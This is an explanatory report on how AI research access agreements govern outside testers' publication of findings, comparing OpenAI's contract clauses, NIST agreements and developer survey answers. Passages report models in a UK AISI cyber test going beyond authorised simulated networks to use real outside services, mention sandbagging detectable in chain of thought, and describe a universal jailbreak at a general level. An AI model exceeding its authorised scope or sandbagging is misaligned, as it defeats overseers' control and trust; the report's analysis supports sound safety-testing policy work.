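# Publication rights and developer review in research access agreements for AI models

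## What is a research access agreement, and what can it say about publication?

A research access agreement sets the terms on which someone outside an AI company may test that company's models. It can be a signed contract or just a set of programme rules that a researcher accepts on joining. The developer is the company that builds the model and grants access. The external tester is the outside person or organisation that tests the model, paid or unpaid. Besides security, payment and permitted uses, the agreement can cover what the tester may tell the public afterwards: whether the tester may publish a paper, who reads it first, how long it must wait and whether it may name the model.

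### Why outsiders need permission

Researchers can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 2, and test it on their own machines. Most leading commercial models are closed, meaning that they run on the developer's servers and outsiders reach them through a chat application or an API, which lets a program send prompts and collect the answers. All testing of a closed model depends to some degree on the developer's consent, because the developer can close an account. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) calls developers gatekeepers who can favour research that fits their priorities or threatens them less commercially.

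Tests of safeguards especially conflict with ordinary terms of use, because the tester has to ask for the content that the terms forbid, and the developer cannot tell an honest tester from a criminal. Harrington and Vermeulen report that researchers who checked whether the image generator Midjourney would produce copyright-infringing pictures lost several paid accounts without a refund. Testers also face some legal risk under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to enter a computer system without authorisation. The Supreme Court narrowed the act in 2021, and a tester who only sends prompts through a valid account has arguably only broken the terms of service, but the point remains unclear. Some developers therefore offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith under stated rules. Of the six developers in the 2024 study, only OpenAI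 and Anthropic had an explicit safe harbour, and theirs covered security research.

An ordinary account also limits what a tester can learn. When a public product refuses a dangerous question, the tester often cannot tell whether the model lacks the answer or a filter stopped it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that limits on the number of queries can leave too few samples for sound statistics, and that tests on a released product come too late to inform the decision to release it. They sort access into three levels. Black-box access means sending prompts and reading the responses. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, or lets the tester train the model further on their own data. White-box access gives the tester full access to the internals.

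Even at the black-box depth, several things that testers want are out of an ordinary customer's reach:

- a non-public model, meaning a model, version or snapshot that the developer has not released to the general public
- a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, however harmful, and so shows what the model can do with its safeguards gone
- the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers.

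According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company gave several testing organisations access to the chain of thought because some deception shows up only there. For example, a model's reasoning may be the only evidence of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test.

### The routes of access

The most limited form of access is an ordinary account under the ordinary terms. Much outside research on closed models happens this way, and it needs no special contract. The drawback is that good-faith researchers can breach company policy and lose their accounts, as Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* warns.

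Researcher programmes make access to public models cheaper but don't expand it. OpenAI offers up to $1,000 of API credits, valid for twelve months on its publicly available models, and recipients must still follow its usual usage policies. Anthropic gives free credits for safety and alignment research but no access to non-public models. Other programmes give vetted users slightly more access by relaxing the safeguards. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, people with a legitimate need can apply for adjusted safeguards in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

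Bug bounties pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Some are open to anyone, while others are by invitation and can cover systems not yet available to the public. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes one in which researchers from an earlier round attacked an unreleased safeguard system for rewards of up to $25,000.

Pre-deployment testing, which means testing a model before its public release, usually rests on a negotiated contract. Before the release of GPT-5, outside organisations tested it for long autonomous work, deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking. OpenAI names METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, and Irregular, a security firm, among its testers. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, has done similar work on the later GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's testers sign non-disclosure agreements. The company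 offers to pay all of them, though some decline, and says that payment does not depend on the results. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* also invited individual researchers to apply to test unreleased models. Testing periods can be very short. Charnock and colleagues report that outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

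Governments also sign access agreements with developers. On 5 May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for testing before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Its partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024 and continue under revised memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Developers may give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested models with their cyber filters switched off. In one of those tests, in July 2026, UK AISI had deliberately given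 the models internet access, and some of them went beyond the simulated networks they were authorised to attack and used real outside services. In a separate test by Irregular, a configuration mistake let OpenAI models reach the public internet. After these two incidents, OpenAI (2026) promised in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* to review how it handles outside testing, including how it agrees the scope.

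On the last route, the outsider reads the developer's confidential evidence and may never use the model. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), an industry body's account of how its member companies use outside assessors, describes "holistic reviews" that follow a developer's reasoning from test results to the conclusion that a model is safe. OpenAI used a narrower version for gpt-oss, its open-weight model. Its staff trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it, and outside reviewers spent several weeks examining the methods and results. OpenAI then published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest. These reviewers learn things that prompting the model could not reveal, such as training details and internal thresholds. But they are badly placed to discover a new attack, and almost everything they would want to cite belongs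 to the developer.

Confidentiality tends to be stricter when access is deeper. Harrington and Vermeulen found strong expectations of secrecy around pre-release testing, because developers feared leaks about what their models could do. This secrecy makes findings harder for the public to learn about and check. Another team with an account can usually check a finding about a public model, but if only one tester saw a snapshot, the public can learn what was found only through that tester and the developer.

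### The clauses, and the scale they form

A non-disclosure clause lists what counts as confidential and forbids the tester from sharing it. An ownership clause states who owns the results. If the developer owns them, the tester needs a licence to use its own findings in a paper. Some agreements, such as OpenAI's pre-deployment contracts, contain both clauses.

Other clauses deal with the text itself. A notice right lets the developer see a text before publication but not block it. A review right lets the developer ask for specified changes, usually the removal of confidential information. An approval right lets it refuse publication. An embargo is a period during which a finding may not be published. Embargoes are often part of coordinated disclosure, in which the tester tells the developer about a flaw first and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. Redaction is the removal of specific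 content before publication. Some testers add a redaction statement to tell readers whether the missing content mattered to the conclusions.

Put in order, these terms run from free publication to none. Where an example in the table names no company, it is hypothetical.

| Step | What the tester may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Free publication | Publish without asking or telling anyone | A team with an ordinary account posts its study of a public model the day it is finished |
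| Voluntary notice | Publish freely; the developer would like to hear first | An earlier policy of OpenAI invited advance notice, "though not required" |
| Notice right | Publish after sending the text to the developer | A university team sends its manuscript two weeks before submission |
| Embargo | Publish after a fix or a set date | A tester reports a flaw and publishes 90 days later |
| Review right | Publish after dealing with requests for specified changes | The developer asks for the removal of a filter's exact threshold |
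| Approval right | Publish only with the developer's consent | OpenAI approves texts from its pre-deployment testers in writing |
| No publication | Tell the developer and nobody else | A bounty's rules make every submission confidential for good |

OpenAI is near the top of the table for research on its public API. In its *Sharing & publication policy*, the company welcomes publications of this kind but asks researchers to report any safety or security problem at once through its coordinated disclosure programme. One developer can therefore appear at two places in the table, depending on which model the tester used and what they found.

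The order in the table is only approximate. An embargo with no end date amounts to a ban. A right to review can become a right to approve if the agreement defines confidential information broadly enough. For example, if every output of a non-public model is confidential, removing the confidential parts of a paper may mean removing its findings. If the developer never replies, a tester who only has to give notice can publish once the notice period ends, but a tester who needs written approval cannot.

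Limits on naming can apply at any point on the scale. A tester may be free to publish a success rate but not to name the model's developer, or may have to keep its own involvement quiet. Project Glasswing had terms of this second kind. In April 2026 Anthropic began giving selected organisations, about forty by one count, an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find weaknesses in software. The organisations were using the model to find flaws rather than attacking the model itself, but the clauses worked in the same way. Josh Gottheimer, a US congressman, objected in a letter that a hospital or utility could not warn smaller organisations running similar software. *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026), published by his office, reproduces the letter. In May Anthropic told partners that they could generally disclose their participation and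 share findings at their own discretion, subject to responsible-disclosure norms.

Accounts differ on who wanted the secrecy. Gottheimer wrote that Anthropic had required a non-disclosure agreement. *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026) quotes a company spokesperson, who replied that there had never been a specific Glasswing non-disclosure agreement and that the partners had asked for confidentiality themselves. Some feared that attackers would target them. Both accounts can be true of the same contract, and a confidentiality clause may well protect the tester as much as the developer.

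### Attack results, and why a developer may want to control them

These clauses are hardest to apply to attack results. An attack result is a finding that a model's safeguards can be defeated, together with the success rate and test conditions. The most common kind involves a jailbreak, an input that makes a model give answers its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works on many forbidden requests, which makes it far more useful to an attacker than one that unlocks a single answer.

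The success rate and the test conditions are part of the finding. An attack that works once in fifty tries is a different problem from one that works every time. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* accepts reports of planted text hijacking a user's AI agent only if the tester can reproduce the behaviour at least half the time. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists what a test report should contain, subject to security and confidentiality: the model and its settings, the safeguards in place, the number of attempts, the cost and the methods used to draw out the behaviour.

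That playbook also describes how UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 that drew out forbidden hacking content across the malicious queries OpenAI had supplied, including in long exchanges where the model acted as an agent. They used OpenAI's own coding tool to build software that carried the same bypass pattern from one turn to the next. OpenAI's account describes the attack's target, reach and general technique but omits the bypass pattern itself.

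A developer has a safety reason to want that last omission, because anyone who reads a working method before the fix can use it. Charnock and colleagues warn that leaked details of filter weaknesses and ways round them could help attackers. They also mention damage to the company's reputation if worrying behaviour became public. Trade secrets are another concern, because some forms of deep access let a tester work out parts of a model's design. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) are blunter about the commercial motive in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, arguing that limiting researchers' access can spare a company bad headlines, public relations trouble and lawsuits but harms the public interest.

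These motives concern different parts of a result. An attacker most needs the exact prompt. The success rate is less useful to an attacker, though it shows which model to try first, and customers and journalists will compare it. A clause that lets a developer remove the prompt is therefore easier to defend on safety grounds than one that lets it withhold the rate. Most of the clauses above allow either, and their wording seldom shows which the developer intended. Their effect on the public record can be examined: which attack results appear, how late, with what missing and under whose name.

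## How does a publication clause work, line by line?

In November 2025 OpenAI published three excerpts from its contracts with pre-deployment testers as an appendix to its post on external testing. The publication excerpt sets out when a tester may publish. The confidentiality excerpt lists what the tester must keep secret, and the exceptions excerpt lists the cases where secrecy isn't required.

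OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative and refers to "agreements" in the plural. The excerpts probably come from at least two contracts, because their wording differs. The publication and confidentiality excerpts call the tester a "Supplier" and the protected material "Confidential Information". The exceptions excerpt calls the tester a "Researcher" or "Receiving Party" and the material "Proprietary Information". A given tester's contract may not match any of the excerpts exactly.

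### The right to publish and its three conditions

The publication excerpt begins with ownership. The tester either keeps the right to use its "work product", roughly whatever it creates or discovers during the job, or gets that right back from OpenAI under a licence. Which of the two applies depends on parts of the contract that OpenAI left out. The right covers research, academic publication, and scientific or educational purposes, and it comes with three conditions, all of which the tester has to meet:

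1. The use is not commercial.
2. It does not disclose OpenAI's confidential information, unless OpenAI has agreed to that in writing beforehand.
3. The tester submits it to OpenAI for review and written approval before any publication or disclosure.

The excerpt doesn't define "commercial". A university paper is allowed and selling the result to a client clearly isn't, but a security company's free report is harder to classify because it is research that also advertises the company. OpenAI seems to accept such reports in practice, since its examples of work published after review include an assessment of GPT-5 by the security firm Irregular.

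The third condition is an approval right. According to the post, OpenAI reviews texts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpt doesn't limit the review to those grounds, set a deadline for an answer, or name anyone to whom a tester could appeal. Those terms may exist in the unpublished parts of the contract. If they don't, a tester whose paper OpenAI rejected for being embarrassing would have to rely on the general duty of good faith that US law reads into contracts, which is weak protection.

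"Any publication or disclosure" also covers much more than papers. Researchers would need approval to give a conference talk and, it seems, to warn another developer by email that its model may have the same weakness.

The second and third conditions are separate, so a text with nothing confidential in it still needs approval. This requirement doesn't mean that OpenAI routinely refuses. Besides Irregular's assessment, OpenAI cites two other published examples, METR's report on GPT-5 and a report on o1 by Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers. But OpenAI chose these examples, and they don't show how often it has refused a text or how much it has cut.

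### The model's status on the day of publication

Under the publication excerpt, confidential information includes OpenAI's "Non-Public Models", their outputs, and any work product that the tester created or discovered by using them. A model counts as non-public if OpenAI has not released it to the general public "at the time of Supplier's proposed publication date".

So the date of the test doesn't matter. A result can be confidential when the tester finds it but not a month later, because OpenAI has released the model. This is sensible, since there is much less reason to hide what a model can do once it has been released. But only OpenAI controls the release date. If it shelves the model, every result from that model stays confidential under this definition, including results that may have led OpenAI to shelve it.

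The definition also covers "versions and snapshots". A snapshot is a copy of the model saved at some point during its training, and one model can have many. So the public release of a model under a familiar name doesn't make results from an earlier snapshot free to publish. How much this matters depends on which snapshots testers see. OpenAI reports in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that more than 100 outside testers of GPT-4o had several months with various snapshots, which were at different stages of training and had safeguards at different stages of completion. Most of those snapshots can't have been the model released to the public.

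Other testers have worked with models much closer to the released product. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that until recently outside evaluations often used the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo considers this too late, because some of the worst risks may arise while a company is still using the model internally. If developers accept that argument and give testers earlier access, a larger share of the findings will come from snapshots that are never released, and a definition like this one would keep those findings secret.

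It is also unclear whether a model that only selected customers can use has been released to "the general public". On a natural reading it is still non-public, however many customers there are. The treatment of filters is unclear too, because the definition mentions only models, while a jailbreak usually has to get past a filter as well as the model's own training. If OpenAI releases the tested snapshot behind a new filter, the outputs are no longer those of a non-public model, but what the tester learned about the old filter may still be confidential as information about OpenAI's technology.

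### What the tester has to keep secret

The confidentiality excerpt is broader. It treats as confidential any information about OpenAI's business, products, technology or research that the tester gets through the work, along with the tester's own work product and the terms of the agreement. It excludes information that is public through no fault of the tester, that the tester can show it already had, or that the tester rightfully received from someone else who was free to share it.

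The first of these exclusions could matter for jailbreaks. If an unconnected researcher posts the same method on a forum, the method is public and the tester no longer has to keep it secret. The tester's success rate on an unreleased model would still be confidential, because the forum post didn't reveal it.

Under this excerpt, work product is confidential even if the tester produced it on a model that anyone can use. If the same contract contains both this wording and the publication excerpt, it lets the tester publish its work product only if doing so discloses no confidential information, but it treats the work product itself as confidential information. A court would probably try to interpret the contract so that the right to publish still has some effect, perhaps by applying the narrower definition in the publication excerpt to research papers. A cautious university lawyer would ask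 OpenAI for written permission, which the tester needs anyway.

The tester also promises to use the information only for its work for OpenAI. Read literally, this would stop a tester from trying a jailbreak it found for OpenAI on a rival's model, although jailbreaks often carry over between models. The publication excerpt's right to use work product for research may loosen this restriction, if it applies.

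Keeping the terms secret affects readers more than testers. A tester bound to secrecy cannot tell readers that OpenAI had to approve the report, or that a section is missing because of the contract. OpenAI has published excerpts of the terms, but readers still can't tell which tester signed which version.

### When the duty of secrecy ends

Under the exceptions excerpt, confidentiality lapses two years after the information is disclosed, except for trade secrets, which stay protected for as long as they remain trade secrets. In US law, a trade secret is roughly information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect.

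The wording fits a document that OpenAI hands over better than it fits a jailbreak, which the tester found and nobody disclosed to them. The two years might run from the day OpenAI gave access to the snapshot or from the day the attack first worked. Whether a jailbreak can be a trade secret at all is also debatable. OpenAI could argue that a working attack reveals how its filters are built. But once the company has fixed the flaw and retired the model, the secret seems to have no commercial value beyond protecting it from embarrassment. Training methods and filter thresholds have a much stronger claim to being trade secrets.

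The same excerpt immediately exempts some research from confidentiality. Information in a researcher's non-commercial research or academic publication is exempt if OpenAI has approved it in writing, or if it results from a version that OpenAI has made generally available to the public. A parenthesis rules out results from any other version. The excerpt also exempts information that the tester's staff developed independently, if those staff had no access to OpenAI's protected information. Finally, it permits disclosures that a law or court order requires, if the tester tries to limit them and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings.

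All of these exceptions follow the words "without granting any right or license", so they lift only the duty of secrecy. Where OpenAI owns the work product, a tester whose duty of secrecy has lapsed may still need the licence in the publication excerpt, which is subject to approval.

### Where the excerpts pull apart

Suppose a tester under contract finds a jailbreak on a model that is already public. Under the publication excerpt, the tester needs OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. Under the exceptions excerpt, an academic paper on the result is exempt from confidentiality without approval, because either approval or public availability is enough. Under the confidentiality excerpt, the result is confidential because it is work product, even though the model is public.

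Some testers have probably had more freedom than others, although a single contract could contain the first two rules without contradiction. The exceptions excerpt would remove the duty of secrecy, and the requirement to get approval would still apply. Testers who have promised to keep their terms secret can't easily find out whether others have more freedom, because comparing contracts would break that promise.

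### One jailbreak at five points in time

An invented example shows how much these differences matter. On 1 March, a university laboratory testing an unreleased snapshot of an OpenAI model finds a jailbreak that works on 42 of 60 forbidden requests. OpenAI releases the model on 1 April. The laboratory wants to publish a non-commercial paper that includes the jailbreak prompt, the success rate and the test conditions.

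| When | Under the publication excerpt | Under the exceptions excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March, before release | Only if OpenAI permits disclosure of the result and approves the text | Only what OpenAI approves in writing |
| 1 May, if the snapshot is the released model | The result is no longer confidential, but OpenAI must approve the text | The laboratory may publish without approval |
| 1 May, if OpenAI never released the snapshot | As on 15 March | As on 15 March |
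| After a repeat of the test on the public model | The new result needs approval of the text; the old one stays confidential | The new result is free; the old one stays confidential |
| Three years later, if OpenAI never released the snapshot | As on 15 March | Secrecy has lapsed, unless the result is a trade secret |

On 15 March the laboratory can tell OpenAI about the flaw, but it needs permission to tell anyone else. A voluntary warning to a government institute would count as a disclosure, since no law or court order compels it. The laboratory can start the approval process early. If it sends OpenAI a draft on 15 March proposing publication on 1 May, whether the model counts as non-public depends on its status on 1 May. The laboratory would be taking the risk that OpenAI does not release this exact snapshot by then.

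On 1 May, the public-version exemption depends on whether OpenAI released the same snapshot the laboratory tested. The laboratory may not know, because two snapshots can behave almost identically in conversation and only OpenAI can say for certain which one it released. A tester who wants to rely on the exemption therefore needs OpenAI to identify the version, even where it doesn't need OpenAI's approval.

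Repeating the test on the public model only partly solves this problem. Suppose the laboratory runs the same 60 requests and the jailbreak now works on 15. It can publish that figure, subject to approval if its contract contains the publication excerpt. It can't publish the 42 successes from before release, so readers see a success rate of 25% without learning that it was 70% a few weeks before release. They can't tell whether OpenAI fixed most of the problem or the attack was never very good. The omission could just as easily make the laboratory look better as be unfair to OpenAI, because a drop from 70% to 25% would be evidence that the company had acted on the report.

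The prompt is arguably still confidential under the publication excerpt because the laboratory discovered it using a non-public snapshot, even though anyone can now type it into the public product and see it work. One could counter that its success on the public model is a new discovery. The excerpt doesn't settle the question, so in practice whoever approves the text decides.

The two excerpts differ most after three years. The publication excerpt has no time limit, so the result from the unreleased snapshot is still confidential. Under the exceptions excerpt, its confidentiality probably ended a year earlier. By then the finding is unlikely to help an attacker, but it could still help a historian of the field or a researcher who wants to know whether safeguards improve between training and release.

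### What OpenAI's newer agreements change

In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let staff of four outside organisations work inside the company as "embedded" assessors. Two of them have described terms that differ from the 2025 excerpts on several of these points.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists the terms on which the nonprofit research lab will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce has editorial control of its report. OpenAI receives the report before release and may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may tell readers if those restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It can take a dispute over redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted findings.

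The new terms give a right of review, whereas the 2025 publication excerpt gives a right of approval. They also add a redaction statement and a route of appeal. However, they are no looser on unreleased models. Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model but may not publish results related to internal-only models. Its announcement mentions no exception for written permission and no end date for the ban. If the invented laboratory had these terms and OpenAI never released its snapshot, the board committee would learn about the 42 successes but the public would not.

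The terms for Apollo Research, whose staff will be at OpenAI for four months, limit the grounds on which OpenAI may request redactions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, under which OpenAI may request the redaction of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". The 2025 wording lacked this limit. It will be hard to enforce, because many unfavourable findings about an unreleased model are also confidential, and OpenAI can always give confidentiality as its reason. Apollo is protected by its right to explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them.

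Apollo may publish information it learns from talking to OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so.

The terms are also no longer secret, at least for Apollo. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. The paper calls this "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the pilot. Under the 2025 confidentiality excerpt, such an explanation would have needed permission.

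The 2025 excerpts contain no embargo, but OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, published in September 2026, would give developers time to fix findings before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay has a clear safety justification when the finding is a working jailbreak. The justification is weaker when the finding is a flaw in an internal test, because no attacker could use it.

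### How the US standards agency's agreements compare

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, uses agreements that give the government much of the control over publication. Its AI consortium, announced in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, brings together outside organisations to work on measuring and testing AI. Members sign a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard contract between a US federal laboratory and an outside partner. Membership does not provide access to unreleased models. According to a March 2026 presentation (NIST, 2026), more than 290 organisations are under the consortium agreement, while privileged access to leading developers' models is granted through separate memoranda. These provide for the confidential sharing of results and waive the terms of service so that government testers can attempt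 jailbreaks.

NIST renamed the consortium in May 2026 and sent existing members an amended agreement. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, members may now describe the consortium publicly only in a set paragraph, which includes a statement that NIST endorses no product. They may repost announcements only if NIST is the original source. A member who wants to publish an opinion article must send the draft to NIST, whose staff review it and clear it with the agency's public affairs office. The FAQs list no grounds for refusal and set no deadline for a reply. The rule resembles OpenAI's approval clause in both respects, but the reviewer is a public agency that doesn't sell models.

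This rule is about what members say in public and shouldn't be read as a rule on research findings. Article 4 of the 2023 agreement template separately covers proprietary information and the publication of results.

Another NIST template, the *ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) Data Transfer Agreement*, reverses the usual arrangement. In the ARIA programme, a developer gives NIST access to a chat system, and NIST has people test it, including by trying to break its safeguards. The agreement protects the developer's connecting software and access credentials as proprietary but classes the system's replies as non-proprietary. NIST may publish those replies, the conversation logs, the assessors' scores and its own analysis at its discretion, after removing the users' and assessors' personal details.

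The developer has no right to review the text or delay its publication. It may release its own system's replies once the project ends, but not the rest of the logs. It can leave the programme on thirty days' notice, and NIST keeps the right to use replies generated before then.

| | OpenAI's publication excerpt (2025) | NIST's rule on consortium members' opinion articles (2026) | NIST's ARIA agreement |
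|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews the text | The developer | NIST | Nobody on the developer's side |
| Grounds for refusal | None listed | None listed | Not applicable |
| Deadline for a reply | None listed | None listed | Not applicable |
| Status of the model's replies | Confidential until the model is public | Not covered | Non-proprietary from the start |

If the hypothetical laboratory's jailbreak had turned up in an ARIA test, NIST could have published the prompt and the 42 successes on 15 March, whether or not the developer ever released the system. The agreement does not distinguish between public and unreleased models, because it classifies the replies before anyone has generated them. A developer that objects to those terms can decline to submit its system.

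The stakes in ARIA are much lower, which helps explain why a developer might accept these terms. The pilot scenarios involve television spoilers, meal planning and finding a route, and NIST states that the results are not for oversight or certification. A developer would have far more to lose by agreeing to the same terms for a helpful-only model that answers questions about pathogens, and the public would have more to lose if the replies appeared in full. But the template shows that drafters can choose whether a model's outputs are confidential. A contract could protect credentials, filter designs and dangerous replies while leaving success rates out of the definition of confidential information.

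## Which publication terms do developers and government institutes use?

The best comparison across developers comes from the company surveys behind the *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology and grades AI companies on safety twice a year. The institute asks each company which publication arrangements applied to what outside testers found before the company released its most capable public model. Companies can select all that apply from six options or write in another.

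In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute published survey answers from OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. In summer 2026, it graded nine companies, five of which returned the survey: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). The table shows every box the companies ticked for this question in the two surveys.

| Arrangement | OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI, 2026 | Anthropic, 2026 | Google DeepMind, 2026 | Zhipu AI, 2025 |
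|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester may publish without approval once the model is out | Yes | Yes | | | Yes |
| Tester may publish after company review and possible redaction | Yes | Yes | Yes | | Yes |
| Company has promised to reprint an independent report without redactions | | | | | Yes |
| Company publishes the report after review and possible redaction | Yes | Yes | | | Yes |
| Company writes its own summary of the findings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
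| Findings stay internal | | Yes | | | |

### What the companies' answers mean

OpenAI ticked the most boxes in 2026, but its notes add restrictions. Testers may publish without approval only if they run their tests independently on the released model, which is roughly the freedom that any customer has. They need prior approval to publish results from before release, as in the 2025 contract excerpts. OpenAI names METR, UK AISI and SecureBio as testers that have published independently.

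OpenAI also has the final say over what goes into its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. Sometimes it prints agreed excerpts from a tester's report, and sometimes it writes its own summary, which it shows the tester before release to confirm the facts. A tester who still thinks the card understates a result can't easily correct it in public, because a rebuttal that uses the pre-release results also needs OpenAI's approval. The tester can repeat the work on the released model, but the results may differ.

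The option in the last row of the table was also in the 2025 survey, but OpenAI left it blank then. Either some findings began to stay internal between the two surveys, or OpenAI answered more fully the second time. OpenAI explains that some testers prefer not to share their full findings publicly, citing some of the government testing by CAISI and UK AISI as examples.

Anthropic ticked two boxes and added no notes. The only tester it named in the survey was UK AISI, for cyber tests, and it referred to its system cards for the rest. Its *Voluntary commitments* page also lists CAISI and METR as outside evaluators. Anthropic's answer may therefore describe the terms for only one government institute testing one model, Claude Opus 4.7, and is weak evidence of the terms a private testing company would get.

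Google DeepMind's arrangement gives testers the least control over what is published. The company writes high-level summaries for its model cards and technical reports, and it has the final say over them. Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on these terms. If the hypothetical laboratory from the previous section had broken a Gemini model on 42 of 60 requests, readers might learn only that outside testers had found some weaknesses. OpenAI shows testers its summaries before publishing them, but Google DeepMind didn't mention doing so. It said that it pays testers for their time and has measures to keep payment independent of their conclusions.

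Meta left the question blank, although it named eight outside organisations for its model Muse Spark. Scale AI tested the model's resistance to harmful requests, and HandshakeAI tested its robustness against jailbreaks. Both tests are the kind of work that produces attack results, but it is unknown whether either firm may publish anything. The institute notes only that Meta's report summarises Apollo's findings.

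Zhipu AI gave the most generous answer in 2025, and it is the only company to have promised an unredacted reprint. But in the same survey it wrote that it *intended* to share its model with independent organisations it preferred not to name, so its answer probably described plans. A year later, as Z.ai, it reported that it had commissioned no outside tests before release. xAI had commissioned none in 2025 and didn't return the 2026 survey. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't return it either, and the institute found no public mention of outside testing before release for those three.

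The companies supplied all of these answers themselves, and the institute didn't ask how many testers worked under each arrangement, on what grounds the company could request redactions, how long review took, or whether the company had ever refused to approve a text. It also didn't separate attack results from other findings, so a developer that let testers publish scores on biology questions but held back every jailbreak would give the same answers as one that treated both alike.

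The law fills few of these gaps. According to the institute's summary, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require a large developer's transparency report to summarise how far third-party evaluators were involved. Publication of the evaluators' findings still depends on the contract. From 2028, the Illinois measure also requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, and to post a summary and a redacted copy of the full report within 30 days of receiving it. This requirement covers audits of whether a company has met its obligations under its safety framework, but not the findings of testers who attack models.

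### Programmes open to academics

Academics who get subsidised access to public models face much lighter terms. OpenAI asks researchers to read its publication policy before they apply to its Researcher Access Program. Neither the application page nor the *Researcher Access Program FAQ* requires them to submit a draft, give notice before publishing or acknowledge OpenAI in the paper.

OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy* is nearly as permissive. Nothing in it lets OpenAI stop or delay a paper, but it does warn that OpenAI "may want to take appropriate actions to protect our users" when a publication concerns security or misuse. The policy doesn't define those actions, which would include fixing any flaw the paper reports and might include suspending the researcher's account.

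The policy is dated. Its suggested wording for disclosing AI help still refers to GPT-3, and much of the policy concerns novels and social media posts. One rule could still restrict jailbreak researchers. People who post the model's outputs on social media must not share content that violates OpenAI's content policy, and the output of a successful jailbreak usually does. The part on research has no such limit, so the policy seems to let a paper print a transcript that its author may not post on social media.

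The programme is open to people affiliated with a university or other research organisation and to nonprofits that do research. This excludes the independent hobbyists who find many jailbreaks. According to the FAQ, researchers who think their work got them banned should appeal through the help centre.

Anthropic's terms for its comparable programme look similar, as far as they are public. In 2024, Anthropic's *How can I access the Claude API for alignment research purposes* asked applicants for their institution, their role, links to earlier work and two or three sentences about the research plan. It did not ask to see the results. In a separate programme of credits for scientists, researchers take part in surveys and interviews, and Anthropic may publish anonymised, aggregated findings from them.

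### What the ordinary terms forbid

A researcher on one of these programmes still has an ordinary account with ordinary terms, which favour the researcher on ownership. Under OpenAI's *Business Terms*, an older text that covered API use, the customer owns everything the model writes. The confidentiality clause binds both parties and treats the customer's prompts and the model's replies as confidential information. Because the customer owns them, the clause mainly restrains OpenAI, and a researcher who publishes a transcript is disclosing their own material. Under the pre-deployment excerpts, however, a transcript from an unreleased model is confidential to OpenAI.

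OpenAI restricts the testing itself. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards", in the same list as weapons development and terrorism. The policies define neither phrase. Both bans were already in the 2025 version. A 2025 copy of OpenAI's separate agreement for business customers also forbids them to bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations.

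No clause restricts publication, so a researcher with an ordinary OpenAI account may publish a jailbreak paper without asking anyone. But the paper shows that the researcher broke OpenAI's rules, and OpenAI can respond by closing the account. Researchers who need their accounts for the next study therefore have a reason to withhold their results or choose a safer topic. Harrington and Vermeulen found in 2024 that few developers had an adequate appeals process for researchers who lost access.

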